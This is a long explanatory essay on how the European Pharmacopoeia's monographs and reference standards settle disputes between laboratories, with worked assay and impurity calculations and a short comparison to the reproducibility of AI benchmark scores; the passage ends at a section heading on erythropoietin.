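# The European Pharmacopoeia's monographs and reference standards, and whether AI testing could have an equivalent

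## What are the European Pharmacopoeia, its monographs and its reference standards?

The European Pharmacopoeia is the official collection of quality standards and test methods for medicines and their ingredients in Europe. It is legally binding in 39 states, all parties to a 1964 convention of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation separate from the European Union. The Council's European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines and HealthCare (EDQM) publishes the book and supplies laboratories with reference standards, which are small quantities of well-characterised material that many of the book's tests require.

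The book exists because laboratories can disagree about whether the same medicine meets the rules. In an invented example, a manufacturer makes a batch of tablets that should each contain 100 mg of a drug, and the rules accept 95% to 105% of that amount. The manufacturer's laboratory measures the batch three times and gets 97.0%, 97.2% and 97.4%, so it passes the medicine. A government laboratory in another country measures the same batch and gets 94.1%, 94.2% and 94.3%, so it fails the medicine. The tablets may have deteriorated on the way, one detector may read low, or one chemist may have shaken the crushed tablets in solvent for five minutes and the other for thirty. Nobody can tell from these six numbers whether the medicine or the testing is at fault.

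A pharmacopoeia helps narrow that down. The Council of Europe's *The European Pharmacopoeia* (2024) describes one as a set of directions for checking that medicines and their ingredients are safe and of good quality. If both laboratories follow the same directions, shaking time, at least, can no longer explain why their results differ.

### Why eight countries wanted a common book

National pharmacopoeias are much older than the European one. Belgium had its own by 1823, and by the 1960s almost every industrialised country had one with the force of law. But their standards varied so much that they seriously hindered the international manufacture and distribution of medicines, according to the Belgian government's bill to approve the convention (Chambre des Représentants, *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention*, 1969).

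Governments had tried to fix this before. Under the Brussels agreements of 1906 and 1929, a number of them set common rules for highly potent drugs. The World Health Organization (WHO) then published an *International Pharmacopoeia* in two volumes, in 1951 and 1955, and in 1952 it adopted a protocol ending the Brussels agreements. But the WHO book was only a recommendation, so no binding international standard remained. The Belgian memorandum is blunt about why the recommendation failed. The WHO's experts did not represent their countries and worked without contact with the national pharmacopoeia authorities. They also wanted a text that every country could accept, so they settled on compromises that the richer countries thought too lax. (That is one government's account, written to win votes for the alternative, and it should be read that way.)

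The six founding members of the European Economic Community wanted medicines to move freely between them, and in January 1963 their experts agreed unanimously that this required a common pharmacopoeia with legal force in all six. A year later, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Institution of a European Pharmacopoeia* (1964) called uniform standards increasingly urgent because of "the rising tempo of international trade". The United Kingdom and Switzerland joined the six in this effort.

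The result was the Council of Europe's *Convention on the Elaboration of a European Pharmacopoeia*, which opened for signature on 22 July 1964. It names the governments of Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Besides trade, its preamble cites the need to write specifications faster for the growing number of new medicinal substances reaching the market. The parties undertook to write a common pharmacopoeia step by step and to make its texts the official standards in their own countries.

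The signatories were slow to complete the formalities. West Germany signed only in June 1965, and its government sent the ratification bill to parliament in February 1973 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 22. Juli 1964*, 1973). The convention needed eight ratifications to enter into force, and other states could join only afterwards, so any of the original eight could delay it. The signatories had foreseen this and agreed to apply the convention provisionally in the meantime. The first edition of the pharmacopoeia came out in 1969, with just over 100 monographs.

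According to *The Need for Pharmacopeial Harmonization* (Keitel, 2013), the founders knew that existing national standards are hard to reconcile, so their first texts covered substances for which no member state had a standard. They took on substances with conflicting national texts only after some years of working together.

### What the book contains, and how large it is

The basic unit of the Pharmacopoeia is the monograph, a text on one substance or product that gives its definition, its tests and the limits it must meet. A recent example is the lung cancer drug alectinib, which has one monograph for its active ingredient, alectinib hydrochloride, and another for the capsules. General chapters each describe a method or principle that many monographs refer to, so a monograph can cite the chapter on atomic absorption spectrometry, for example, instead of explaining the technique.

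Published counts of the monographs differ. The Council of Europe wrote of "over 3,000" in July 2024. The EDQM gave exact figures for early 2024: 2,506 monographs and 392 general texts, plus about 2,900 descriptions of reagents, the chemicals that the tests use up. The monographs and general texts together total fewer than 3,000, so the EDQM's count looks more reliable. The general texts include some general monographs, which set requirements for a whole class of products, so there are somewhat fewer than 392 general chapters.

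The EDQM now publishes the Pharmacopoeia online only, in one edition a year made up of three issues. Until 2025, it used a three-year cycle with printed supplements. Each issue has a date by which everyone must comply. Issue 12.3 has applied since 1 July 2026. Issue 13.1 will apply from 1 January 2027 (Hornbeck, 2026, *European Pharmacopoeia Issue 13.1 published with new and revised texts*), and Issue 13.2 from 1 April 2027.

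The list of changes in that last issue, the European Pharmacopoeia's *New Content, Issue 13.2* (2026), shows how much of the work is maintenance. It has five new monographs, two for alectinib and three for herbal drugs, and two new general chapters, compared with 31 revised monographs and 13 revised general chapters. The revised texts cover common substances such as ethanol, glycerol and liquid paraffin. Four monographs are removed, three of them on forms of ephedrine. Users had until the end of August 2026 to adopt corrections of errors, but the new and revised texts do not become binding until the following April.

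The 39 states approve the texts through a commission of national delegations, and many other countries use them voluntarily. The EDQM's *The European Pharmacopoeia*, part of its annual report for 2023, puts the number of countries that apply the texts at 130. The European Union is itself a party to the convention, and its pharmaceutical legislation refers to the Pharmacopoeia's standards. In 2024, 33 observers were also contributing to the commission's work.

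### The other half: reference standards

Both laboratories may follow the written instructions exactly and still disagree about the tablets, because an instrument measures a signal, such as the height of a peak on a chart, and somebody has to convert that signal into milligrams.

A reference standard is an officially adopted, well-characterised batch of material that laboratories compare their samples against. In the invented case, suppose both laboratories test the same standard, which contains a known amount of the drug, alongside the tablets. The manufacturer's instrument reads the standard at 100.1% of its official value, and the government's reads it at 97.0%, about 3% low. Each laboratory then divides its average result for the tablets by its result for the standard. The manufacturer gets 97.2 / 100.1, or 97.1%, and the government laboratory gets 94.2 / 97.0, also 97.1%. The tablets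 pass in both countries, and the original disagreement came from the calibration of the government's instrument.

Dividing by the standard cancels an error only if the error affects the standard and the sample alike. If one chemist fails to extract all of the drug from the crushed tablets, comparison with the standard will not reveal the error, because the standard arrives as a powder and needs no extraction. The written method has to prevent that error. If the official value of the standard is itself wrong, the two laboratories' results will agree but both will be wrong.

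Besides measuring content, reference standards serve to confirm that a substance is what its label claims and to control impurities that the manufacturing process may leave behind, according to *Structure*, the EDQM's description of its own departments. The EDQM had 3,171 reference standards in 2023 and shipped them directly to 135 countries that year, according to its *Reference standards*.

The reference standards come in three main kinds. Chemical reference substances, the simplest kind, are batches of a drug or of one of its known impurities. Herbal reference standards are used for plant medicines. A peppermint leaf, for example, contains many compounds, so an analyst often has to compare the whole pattern of compounds rather than measure just one. Biological reference preparations are used for products such as vaccines and blood proteins, whose strength is measured by their effect in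 a biological test, not by weight. The EDQM's published list also includes a few reference spectra, which are recorded patterns rather than materials.

The kind of reference standard depends on the test as much as on the product. In 2023 the European Pharmacopoeia Commission, the book's governing body, adopted a replacement batch of erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Although the hormone is a biological medicine, the batch counts as a chemical reference substance because laboratories use it in physical and chemical tests. That year the Commission also adopted biological preparations for immunoglobulin (antibodies from donated blood) and for an impurity in albumin, another blood protein.

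### Who uses them

Every manufacturer that wants to sell in the 39 states has to meet the standards. Licensing authorities rely on the same texts when they decide whether a medicine may go on the market. A maker of an active ingredient can ask the EDQM to certify that the relevant monograph adequately controls the ingredient's quality, and national authorities recognise that certificate.

The third group is the official medicines control laboratories, public laboratories that test medicines for the authorities, independently of manufacturers. Their network covers 34 European countries and seven others, according to the EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*. In 2023 the network completed roughly 1,300 testing projects on medicines licensed in several European countries at once. In 3.4% of them, about 44 projects, a laboratory reported at least one result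 outside the product's approved limits. Each such result can start a real dispute of the kind described above. The laboratories also accept one another's results to avoid repeating work, which makes sense only if the same test would give much the same result in any of them.

### Four words for how good a measurement is

Laboratory scientists have separate terms for the different ways in which results can agree or fail to agree, and people often mix them up.

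Repeatability is the agreement between results when one laboratory measures the same thing several times under the same conditions. It was good in the tablet example, where each laboratory's results stayed within 0.4 percentage points of each other. Reproducibility is the agreement between different laboratories, with different staff and equipment. It was poor in the example, since the two laboratories' averages were three percentage points apart. Good repeatability is very little evidence of good reproducibility, because a badly calibrated instrument can give the same wrong result every time.

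Accuracy is how close a result lies to the true value. It is the hardest property to check because nobody has direct access to the true content of a batch of tablets, so a laboratory can only compare its result with a reference. Traceability makes that comparison meaningful. A result is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons connects it to an agreed reference, with a stated uncertainty at each link. For a simple chemical, the chain can run back to the kilogram. For a vaccine, no such natural unit exists, so the chain ends at a particular batch of material to which experts have agreed to assign a number of units. This convention works as long as everyone uses it.

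### The same trouble in AI testing

People test AI models with benchmarks and evaluation harnesses. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 programming problems with a point for each program that runs correctly. The evaluation harness is the software that gives the model the tasks, collects its answers and scores them. Many models now work as agents, taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line. For agents, the harness also includes those tools and the model's instructions. In laboratory terms, the model is the sample, and the benchmark and harness together are the method.

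Two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and report different scores, say 62% and 71%. One may have allowed ten minutes per task and the other an hour, or one may have let the model retry after an error. They may also have worded the instructions differently or used different rules for marking an answer correct. Testers call drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and a team that is better at it will get a higher score from the same model. Repeatability is imperfect too, because models usually generate text partly at random, so a single tester's score will vary between runs even with an unchanged set-up. Accuracy is harder to define. A tablet contains a definite mass of drug whether or not anyone measures it, but it is far from obvious that a model has one true score independent of the tools and time it gets. In this respect a model is more like the vaccine than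 the tablet. These problems matter little if the score only feeds a league table. But if a regulator or developer has decided that extra safeguards apply from 65% upwards, the two testers, like the two laboratories, reach opposite verdicts, and nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the difference lies in the model or in the testing.

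## How does a monograph turn a sample into a pass or a fail?

When two laboratories disagree about a medicine, they go back to the monograph. Raltegravir potassium is a convenient example because the EDQM uses it in its training material. Raltegravir treats HIV infection, and patients take it as the potassium salt in a 400 mg tablet, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Summary of Product Characteristics* for the brand Isentress. The raltegravir potassium monograph covers the powder that goes into the tablets. The tablets and a chewable version have their own monographs.

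Monographs all follow much the same order, which *Specific monographs* (Rose, 2018) lists for trainees: definition, production, characters, identification, tests, assay, storage, labelling and a list of impurities. Some of these sections do not affect whether a sample passes. "Characters" describes the look and solubility of the substance for information only, so an analyst cannot fail a batch of the painkiller diclofenac sodium for being yellower than its "white or slightly yellowish" description. "Production" sets requirements for the manufacturer that an outside laboratory cannot necessarily check. A sample passes or fails mainly on the definition, the identification, the tests and the assay, which measures how much of the named substance is present. Failing any one of these fails the sample.

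### Definition and identification

The definition gives the substance's chemical name and the limits for its content. For diclofenac sodium, Rose shows limits of 99.0% to 101.0% of the dried substance. The upper limit is above 100% because a measurement can come out higher than the true content.

The width of the limits depends on the method. For an assay by liquid chromatography, Rose gives 96.0% to 102.0% as an example. This allows two percentage points either way for the variability of the assay, and two more on the low side because up to 2% of the powder may be impurities. *Raltegravir Potassium*, a text from the separate US Pharmacopeia, sets limits of 98.0% to 102.0% for that drug, leaving water and solvents out of the calculation. The examples later in this section use these US limits.

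The limits already allow for normal analytical error, so a laboratory may not add its own margin. Lodi (2016), in *European Pharmacopoeia Reference Standards*, quotes the rule from the General Notices, the Pharmacopoeia's opening rules on how to read its other texts: "No further tolerances are to be applied". If the lower limit is 98.0%, a result of 97.9% fails, even if the method is only accurate to within half a per cent.

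Next, the analyst identifies the substance, because a purity measurement is of little use if the powder is the wrong one. For diclofenac sodium, the analyst shines infrared light through the sample and records which wavelengths it absorbs. The pattern is characteristic of the molecule. The analyst then records the pattern of the official diclofenac standard and compares the two. A simple chemical reaction confirms that sodium is present.

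Those two checks are always sufficient. The monograph also offers a cheaper set of checks that a pharmacy can perform. A drop of the sample travels up a coated plate and must leave a spot that matches the standard's in position and size. The analyst also runs a mixture of diclofenac and a similar drug, indometacin, on the same plate. If the mixture does not give two clearly separated spots, the test cannot distinguish the two drugs, and a matching spot is only weak evidence that the sample is diclofenac.

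Official standards are most often used for identification. By Lodi's count, 45% served this purpose in 2016, compared with 17% for assays. A standard for identification has to be the right substance, but users don't need to know exactly how much of it is in the vial.

### Liquid chromatography and the system suitability test

Most of the remaining work on raltegravir potassium relies on liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture into its components and measures each one. The analyst dissolves the sample and injects a few millionths of a litre into a stream of liquid, which a pump forces through a column, a narrow tube packed with very fine particles. Compounds that cling more strongly to the particles come out later. A detector at the far end, often one that measures ultraviolet absorption, records a signal that rises to a peak as each compound passes. The time of the peak helps identify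 the compound, and the area under the peak is proportional to the amount.

Both readings depend on the equipment. A worn column makes peaks overlap, and an ageing lamp makes small peaks disappear into the noise. So the analyst must first run a system suitability test, which checks that the equipment and method perform well enough to judge the sample.

The EDQM's *Purposes and Uses of European Pharmacopoeia Reference Standards* illustrates the check with the antipsychotic risperidone. One risperidone impurity, impurity D, comes out of the column so close to the drug that their peaks overlap. The EDQM sells a standard for this test with a printed chromatogram (the chart of peaks). The analyst's chart must look similar to the printed one, and the dip between the two peaks must be deep enough to give a peak-to-valley ratio of at least 1.5. This ratio is the height of the impurity's peak divided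 by the height of the lowest point between it and the drug's peak. In an invented example, an impurity peak 3 units high beside a dip that falls to 2 units gives exactly 1.5 and passes. If the column deteriorates and the dip falls only to 2.5 units, the ratio is 1.2 and the system fails.

General chapter 2.2.46, on chromatography, sets further requirements for every monograph that uses the technique. *Impurity Control in the European Pharmacopoeia* (Barth, 2023) lists them. The symmetry factor, which measures how lopsided a peak is, must be between 0.8 and 1.8. The smallest amount of an impurity that counts must give a signal at least ten times the background noise, because otherwise a chart might show no impurity only because the detector wasn't sensitive enough to pick it up.

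When the system fails the suitability test, the laboratory has no result and can neither pass nor fail the sample. The analyst has to find the fault, perhaps by fitting a new column or making up fresh liquid, and run the test again. Chapter 2.2.46 also permits certain adjustments to the printed conditions. Earlier rules relied more heavily on the suitability test to show that an adjustment was acceptable. Under the current version, passing the test is still necessary but may not be enough. According to the EDQM's *Ph. Eur. Commission adopts harmonised general chapter 2.2.46. Chromatographic separation techniques*, an adjusted procedure may need extra verification, and multiple adjustments call for a risk assessment.

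### Measuring the impurities

The test for "related substances" checks for organic impurities, which may be left over from the synthesis or may form as the drug breaks down. One of raltegravir's impurities differs from the drug only in lacking its fluorine atom. Labmix24's *Raltegravir impurity E*, a dealer's catalogue entry for the official standard, gives its chemical name as 4-defluoro raltegravir.

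The analyst first has to know which peak belongs to which impurity. The time at which a peak appears is weak evidence because it shifts from one column to another, and under the EDQM's *Technical guide for the elaboration of monographs* (2022) even relative times are generally not sufficient. Laboratories therefore inject a standard that contains the impurity and see where its peak falls. For raltegravir, the official standard is called "raltegravir for peak identification".

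An analyst can measure an impurity by comparing its peak with the drug's peak in a diluted solution of the same sample. In an invented example, the analyst dilutes the sample solution a thousandfold, to 0.10% of its strength, and the drug's peak then has an area of 1,000. An impurity peak with an area of 1,400 in the undiluted solution therefore corresponds to 0.14%. The analyst ignores any peak at or below the reporting threshold, typically 0.05% (an area of 500 here), and adds up the rest to get the total for impurities.

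Whether an impurity at 0.14% passes depends on which impurity it is. A monograph can list an impurity by name with its own limit, say 0.2%. Impurities without their own limit share a general one, normally the level above which a manufacturer must work out an impurity's chemical structure. That level is 0.10% for most synthetic drugs taken in doses of up to 2 g a day. At 0.14%, an impurity with the 0.2% limit would therefore pass, but one under the 0.10% general limit would fail.

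The ruler works only if the detector is about equally sensitive to the drug and the impurity. The response factor expresses this:

response factor = (A_impurity / A_drug) × (C_drug / C_impurity)

Here A is the area of the peak and C the concentration that produced it. In Barth's example, an impurity of ascorbic acid (vitamin C) gives a peak of similar area to the vitamin's when it is eight times as concentrated, so its response factor is about 1/8. An analyst who didn't correct for this would report about an eighth of the real amount. For moderate differences, the monograph prints a correction factor, the reciprocal of the response factor, and the analyst multiplies the result by it. Differences of up to about a fifth are not corrected. When the correction factor exceeds 5, the Pharmacopoeia's policy is to measure the impurity against a standard of the impurity itself.

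A laboratory can also go wrong by reading the monograph alone. Barth showed trainees the text on fludrocortisone acetate, a steroid, which in 2023 still allowed up to 1.0% of any one impurity. But a general monograph on all substances for pharmaceutical use applies as well. Under it, manufacturers had to identify impurities above 0.10% and justify the safety of those above 0.15%, so a batch with 0.8% of an unknown impurity met the individual text and still broke the rules. (The EDQM was already revising the old monograph.)

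### The assay

The assay for raltegravir potassium is only a few lines long because it reuses the chromatography from the impurity test. The analyst injects solutions of the sample and the official standard, then calculates the sample's content "taking into account the assigned content of raltegravir potassium CRS" (chemical reference substance). The assigned content is the percentage of raltegravir potassium in the standard's powder, which the EDQM usually derives by subtracting the water, solvents and impurities that several laboratories have found in it.

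Those few lines amount to a formula:

content (%) = (A_sample / A_reference) × (m_reference × P / m_sample)

A is the instrument's signal, m is the mass of powder the analyst weighed out, and P is the standard's assigned content in per cent. The formula holds because the signal is proportional to the amount of drug in solution. If the analyst dissolves both powders in the same volume, the standard's signal is k × m_reference × P and the sample's is k × m_sample × content, where k is the instrument's sensitivity that day. Dividing the second signal by the first cancels k, which differs between laboratories.

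In an invented example, two laboratories test the same batch. Each weighs out 50.0 mg of the standard, which has an assigned content of 99.1%, and 50.2 mg of the sample. Laboratory 2's detector is 12% more sensitive than Laboratory 1's.

| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the standard | 1,000,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Signal from the sample | 1,004,000 | 1,124,480 |
| Sample signal / standard signal | 1.004 | 1.004 |
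| Mass of standard × P / mass of sample | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Content | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Had laboratory 2 converted its signal into milligrams with laboratory 1's calibration, it would have reported 111.0%.

A real calculation also corrects for water in the sample, because the limits for raltegravir potassium apply to the substance without its water. The assigned content of the standard needs no such correction, because it refers to the powder as it comes out of the vial. If water made up 0.5% of the 50.2 mg sample, the corrected content would be 99.6%. Whether the sample passes therefore also depends on the instrument that measures water. The EDQM sells a standard for checking that instrument, a salt containing roughly 170 mg of water per gram. For one common type of instrument, it suggests accepting the instrument if the average of three readings falls between 167.3 and 173.7 mg per gram.

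The impurity test's suitability check also applies to the assay. The laboratory must run the solution that checks separation even where the assay section leaves it out. GMP Compliance's *EDQM publishes new FAQ on System Suitability Test (SST)* reports that the EDQM clarified this in December 2024.

Some assays need no reference standard. For diclofenac sodium, Rose shows a titration, in which the analyst adds acid of known strength until it has reacted with all of the drug. Each millilitre of acid corresponds to 31.81 mg of diclofenac sodium, so 250 mg of the pure substance would use up 7.86 mL. Titration is very precise, which explains the narrow limits of 99.0% to 101.0%, but it is not specific, so an impurity that reacts with the acid is counted as drug. The Pharmacopoeia accepts titration only if the impurity test is selective enough to detect such impurities.

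### Errors that do not cancel

As with the tablets, only errors that affect the standard and the sample equally cancel out. A balance that reads 1% high on everything doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two masses. But if the analyst in laboratory 1 records 50.0 mg of standard and only 49.8 mg reaches the flask, the standard's signal is too low and the sample comes out at 99.5% instead of 99.1%.

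Errors of that size are normal. The EDQM's technical guide assumes an uncertainty of 0.2 mg per weighing, which is 0.4% of a 50 mg portion. Adding the uncertainty in the volume of a 50 mL flask brings the total to 0.43%. The assay requires two such solutions, so the uncertainty of their ratio is about 0.6% if the errors are independent. With 10 mg portions, the weighing error alone would be 2%, as much as the whole allowance for variability in Rose's example. A 2% error hardly matters in an impurity test, where it would turn 0.150% into 0.153%.

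Poor separation is harder to notice. Suppose a sample contains 97.6% drug and 1.5% of an impurity that leaves the column at the same moment and absorbs light equally well. The detector records a single peak, and the assay gives 99.1%. The batch passes, although it should fail because the lower limit is 98.0%. The impurity test uses the same column, so it misses the impurity too. Comparison with the standard doesn't reveal the error, because the standard does not contain that impurity. The system suitability test checks that the column separates the pair of peaks named in the monograph, but it may not catch an unexpected contaminant.

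The standard itself can also cause errors. Laboratories often prepare their own standards for routine work and use the official one to calibrate them. According to Lodi, European manufacturing rules permit these secondary standards if the laboratory can document their traceability to the official one, and the user must justify their suitability. Suppose that laboratory 2 uses its own standard, labelled 99.1%, which has absorbed moisture and really contains 97.1%. Its signal is about 2% too low, so every sample reads about 2% too high. The batch that laboratory 1 measures at 99.1% reads 101.1% at laboratory 2. A substandard batch at 96.5% would read 98.5% and pass, while a perfect one at 100.0% would read 102.1% and fail. Repeating the assay would give the same errors, and the system suitability test would not detect them, since the peaks are still well separated.

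An official standard can also mislead a laboratory that uses it for something other than its official purpose. The official paracetamol standard that Lodi discussed in 2016 had no assigned content, because the monograph used it only for infrared identification and measured the content by titration. Suppliers still sold secondary standards for paracetamol, although there was no official content value to trace them to. Lodi's slide on them has the single word "Traceability" and three question marks. The EDQM tells users that they may assume nothing about a standard's purity where it has assigned no value. (Standards for measuring impurities are an exception, and users can take their content as 100% unless the leaflet gives another figure.) So a laboratory that replaced the titration with chromatography would have a good method and an authentic standard, but no value of P to put into the formula.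 The Pharmacopoeia allows other methods under certain conditions, but a laboratory that changes the method may need a different standard. If it changes the standard, it has to show that the printed method still gives the right result.

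## How is a reference standard made, given a value and replaced?

The assay formula gives the right answer only if P, the assigned content of the official standard, is correct. An ordinary assay compares a powder with a standard, and no standard exists yet, so the EDQM has to determine P another way. For vaccines, hormones and blood products, whose strength cannot be measured by weight, it also needs a unit that experts have agreed on.

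### From candidate powder to official standard

The work is guided by general chapter 5.12, which sets out the Pharmacopoeia's policy on reference standards, and ISO 17034, an international standard for organisations that produce reference materials. The international definition, which Lodi gives trainees, requires a reference material to be homogeneous and stable enough for its intended use. In practice, vials must be alike, including those sold a year apart.

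Work on a standard begins when a new monograph requires one or the stock of an existing one runs low. The EDQM selects particular batches of the substance as candidates and encourages donors to offer material. The donors are often companies that make the drug, and they have an interest in the outcome because laboratories will later compare their batches with the standard. But the candidate doesn't have to be exceptionally pure, because P accounts for whatever else is in the vial, and the donor doesn't decide P.

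The EDQM's laboratory then characterises the candidate, and how much it has to measure depends on the intended use. For a standard used in infrared identification, the laboratory has to show that the powder is the right molecule. A mixture used to locate impurity peaks must contain every impurity the analyst has to find. An assay standard needs a value for its content, which the EDQM usually derives from a study in several laboratories.

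The EDQM's *Framework Agreement on Collaborative Studies* (2021), a contract with the Czech State Institute for Drug Control, shows how such a study runs. The EDQM sends the samples and a protocol, which the Czech laboratory must follow instead of using its own method. The laboratory returns either a report or all of its raw data for the EDQM to analyse. It may not use the samples for anything else, and it needs permission to publish its results. The fee is a flat €500 for a chemical study (impurities by chromatography, plus water), €700 for a microbiological one and €1,000 for a biological one. The EDQM can raise the fee if the laboratory has to buy expensive supplies, and it can refuse to pay for poor work. These are small sums for skilled laboratory work, so the system probably depends on public laboratories wanting to take part. According to the EDQM, 27 official medicines control laboratories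 from 22 countries took part in 2023.

When every laboratory uses the same protocol, differences between their results are likely to come from the laboratories. But if the method gives values that are too high, every laboratory's result will be too high, and their close agreement will be falsely reassuring.

Once it has the results, the EDQM's laboratory submits a report to the European Pharmacopoeia Commission, which adopts the standard. The Commission adopted 235 standards in 2023. Once adopted, a standard is "alone authoritative in case of arbitration" under the General Notices.

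In training slides, Leveau (2019), then the EDQM's head of reference standards, explained that the EDQM weighs each vial as it fills it, so that each contains enough for the prescribed test. A caffeine vial holds 70 mg, and a vial of one mixture of fentanyl impurities holds 0.02 mg.

### Mass balance: measuring everything except the drug

The usual way to find P is a mass balance. The laboratories measure everything in the powder that is not the drug and subtract it from 100%. Suppose, in an invented example, that they get these averages for the raltegravir potassium standard:

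| What they measure | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A chemical reaction that uses up water (Karl Fischer titration) | 0.40% |
| Leftover solvents | Gas chromatography, or heating the powder and weighing the loss | 0.10% |
| Inorganic residue | Burning the powder and weighing the ash | 0.05% |
| Related impurities | Liquid chromatography | 0.35% |

The first three results are percentages of the whole powder. Together they make 0.55%, which leaves 99.45% for the drug and its related impurities. The chromatography result has a different base. The detector does not register water or ash, so 0.35% is the impurities' share of that remaining 99.45%. The drug makes up the other 99.65% of it. The formula is therefore

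P = (100 − water − solvents − residue) × (1 − related impurities / 100)

which gives 99.45 × 0.9965 = 99.1%. This is the assigned content that both laboratories used in the raltegravir example. Water is already among the deductions, so the user need not dry the powder first.

This method is less sensitive to error than measuring the drug directly. Everything other than the drug adds up to about 0.9%, so if the laboratories misjudge that total by a tenth, P changes by only 0.09 percentage points. A 1% error in a direct measurement of the drug would change P by about one percentage point.

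Its weakness is that any impurity that all the methods miss is counted as drug. An ultraviolet detector, for example, barely detects sugars, because they absorb very little ultraviolet light. Suppose the powder contains another 1.0% of such an impurity. The true content is then 98.1%, but the leaflet still gives 99.1%, and every laboratory that uses the standard reports results about 1% too high. A batch of raltegravir potassium with a true content of 97.1% would be reported as 98.1% and pass the lower limit of 98.0%. One defence is to add a detector that does not depend on light absorption. Another is to check the result with an unrelated method, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, which can count the drug's molecules against those of a different reference compound.

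### A leaflet and no certificate

Buyers of reference materials often expect a certificate. Under the international definition that Lodi quotes, a *certified* reference material comes with a certificate that gives the value, its uncertainty and a statement of traceability. But the EDQM issues no certificates of analysis for its standards. It provides an information leaflet with what the user needs for the tests in the monograph: the assigned content for an assay standard, for instance, or a printed chromatogram for a system suitability standard. (It does offer a letter to replace the certificate in cases where a shipment needs paperwork.)

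The leaflet gives no uncertainty for the assigned content. According to Lodi, this is because the uncertainty is negligible compared with the limits in the monograph. That is reasonable for limits of 98.0% to 102.0%, as long as P is correct to about a tenth of a percentage point. The uncertainty matters more when a result is close to a limit. A sample that measures 97.9% with P at 99.1% fails, because the General Notices allow no extra tolerance, but it would have measured 98.1% and passed if the EDQM had set P at 99.3%. Since every laboratory uses the same P, they would at least all fail that sample. The assigned content is a measurement, but once the Commission has adopted it, it also settles disputes.

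Each standard, such as the paracetamol standard without a content figure, is valid only for its stated use because the EDQM has tested it only for that use. A laboratory may use a standard for another purpose, but Leveau told trainees that the laboratory is then responsible for that use.

The vial has no expiry date. Instead, the EDQM's website provides a batch validity statement, which confirms that a batch is official on the day the user prints it. The analyst prints the statement at the time of the test and sticks a label from the vial on it. Leveau's example was a codeine impurity. Batch 5 was official, but batch 4 remained valid until 31 October 2019, so a laboratory that still had batch 4 could keep using it until then. The EDQM's *List of European Pharmacopoeia Reference Standards Effective from 2025/1/13* (2025) has a similar entry for 1-nonadecanol, whose old batch 3 had 18 days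 left. The EDQM does not reissue old statements, so a laboratory that forgets to print one on the day cannot get it later. The EDQM also recommends buying only as much as the analysis requires and weighing the powder as soon as the vial is open. It does not guarantee a vial that somebody has opened and put back in the fridge.

### Monitoring and replacing a batch

The EDQM retests its standards every 12 to 60 months, depending on the substance, its use and the storage conditions, instead of printing an expiry date, which would be a forecast. It repeats the tests from the original characterisation that are most likely to reveal a change, such as water content and purity, and compares the results with the original ones. It decides in advance how much change to allow for each use.

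Leveau presented two cases. In one, a standard for locating impurity peaks still contained every impurity at its second check, but two of them showed a trend that worried the laboratory. The EDQM kept the batch on sale and started work on a replacement. In the other, a standard for measuring the amount of an impurity had degraded in both the vials and the bulk supply. His slide lists total impurities of 6.7% and a content of 93.2%. Anyone who took that powder as 100% pure would overstate the impurity in a medicine by about 7%. The EDQM judged that it should suspend distribution and replace the batch.

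Retesting can also lead to a change in storage. In May 2024 the EDQM moved its betacarotene standard from 5°C to −20°C because of new stability data. It does not share those data with users, so they have to trust that the monitoring works. If a problem affects a batch already on sale, the EDQM warns everyone who ordered it. Leveau advised trainees to be careful with distributors, presumably because the EDQM would not know who the distributors' customers were.

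Replacing a batch of a chemical standard is fairly simple. The new batch gets its own mass balance and assigned content. If batch 4 is 99.1% and batch 5 is 99.6%, a laboratory that uses the right figure for each should get the same result for its sample. An error in batch 4's value does not carry over to batch 5.

Standards also go out of use when the monograph changes. According to the EDQM's *5 new Ph. Eur. reference standard and 13 replacement batches released* (2024), a standard normally stays on sale for six months after its official withdrawal date if there is stock, and stays in the catalogue for twelve months so that users can still print its validity statement.

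### Standards that nobody can weigh

A mass balance is of little use for erythropoietin, a protein hormone whose attached sugar chains vary from molecule to molecule. Two vials containing the same mass can therefore have different effects in a patient. A laboratory has to measure the effect, which has no natural unit.

The WHO defines the unit. It chooses a batch of material as the first international standard, organises an international study of the batch in several laboratories, and assigns the batch a value in International Units. Chapter 5.12, which the EDQM publishes, describes this assignment as arbitrary. The WHO could have given the same vial 100 units or 1,000. Everyone else then measures against the WHO's standard.

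The test for factor VII, a protein that helps blood to clot, shows how this works in the laboratory. The WHO's standard here is freeze-dried plasma, and the British Pharmacopoeia defines one International Unit by the activity in a fixed quantity of it. The analyst finds how much of the medicine, and how much of the standard, it takes to produce another clotting factor at the same rate. The calculation is then

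strength of the medicine = strength of the standard × (amount of standard / amount of medicine)

If the standard contains 10 units per millilitre, and 0.10 mL of it has the same effect as 0.08 mL of the medicine, the medicine contains 10 × 0.10 / 0.08 = 12.5 units per millilitre. The WHO material is scarce, so for routine tests laboratories usually use a European biological reference preparation that other laboratories have calibrated against it.

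Antibiotics can get similar treatment. For amphotericin B, the analyst compares how strongly the sample and the official standard stop a yeast from growing.

Replacing a biological standard is harder than replacing a chemical one. The WHO can only give a new batch a value by comparing it with the old batch while some of the old batch remains. The third batch gets its value from the second, and the fourth from the third, so an error in one comparison passes to every later batch. Suppose each new batch gets a value 2% higher than its real strength. After five replacements, a vial labelled 1,000 units contains only 1,000 / 1.02⁵, or about 906, of the original units. A manufacturer that matches its medicine to the label would give patients about 9% less than before, and every laboratory using the standard would find the dose correct. Random errors are less dangerous because they partly cancel.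 Five independent errors of about 2% typically add up to roughly 4.5%.

Calibrating a European batch against the WHO standard, rather than against the previous European batch, limits the drift by shortening the chain of comparisons. Large batches help because they need fewer replacements. A study can also retest the old batch alongside the new one to check whether its labelled value is still correct. None of these measures can recover the original unit once the first material is gone.

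Regulators can also share the work, which prevents separate units from diverging. The EDQM, the US Food and Drug Administration and Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control ran a joint study to replace two antibody standards, both used to check donated antibodies for those that attack Rhesus-positive red blood cells.

### Erythropoietin, and why it has two standards

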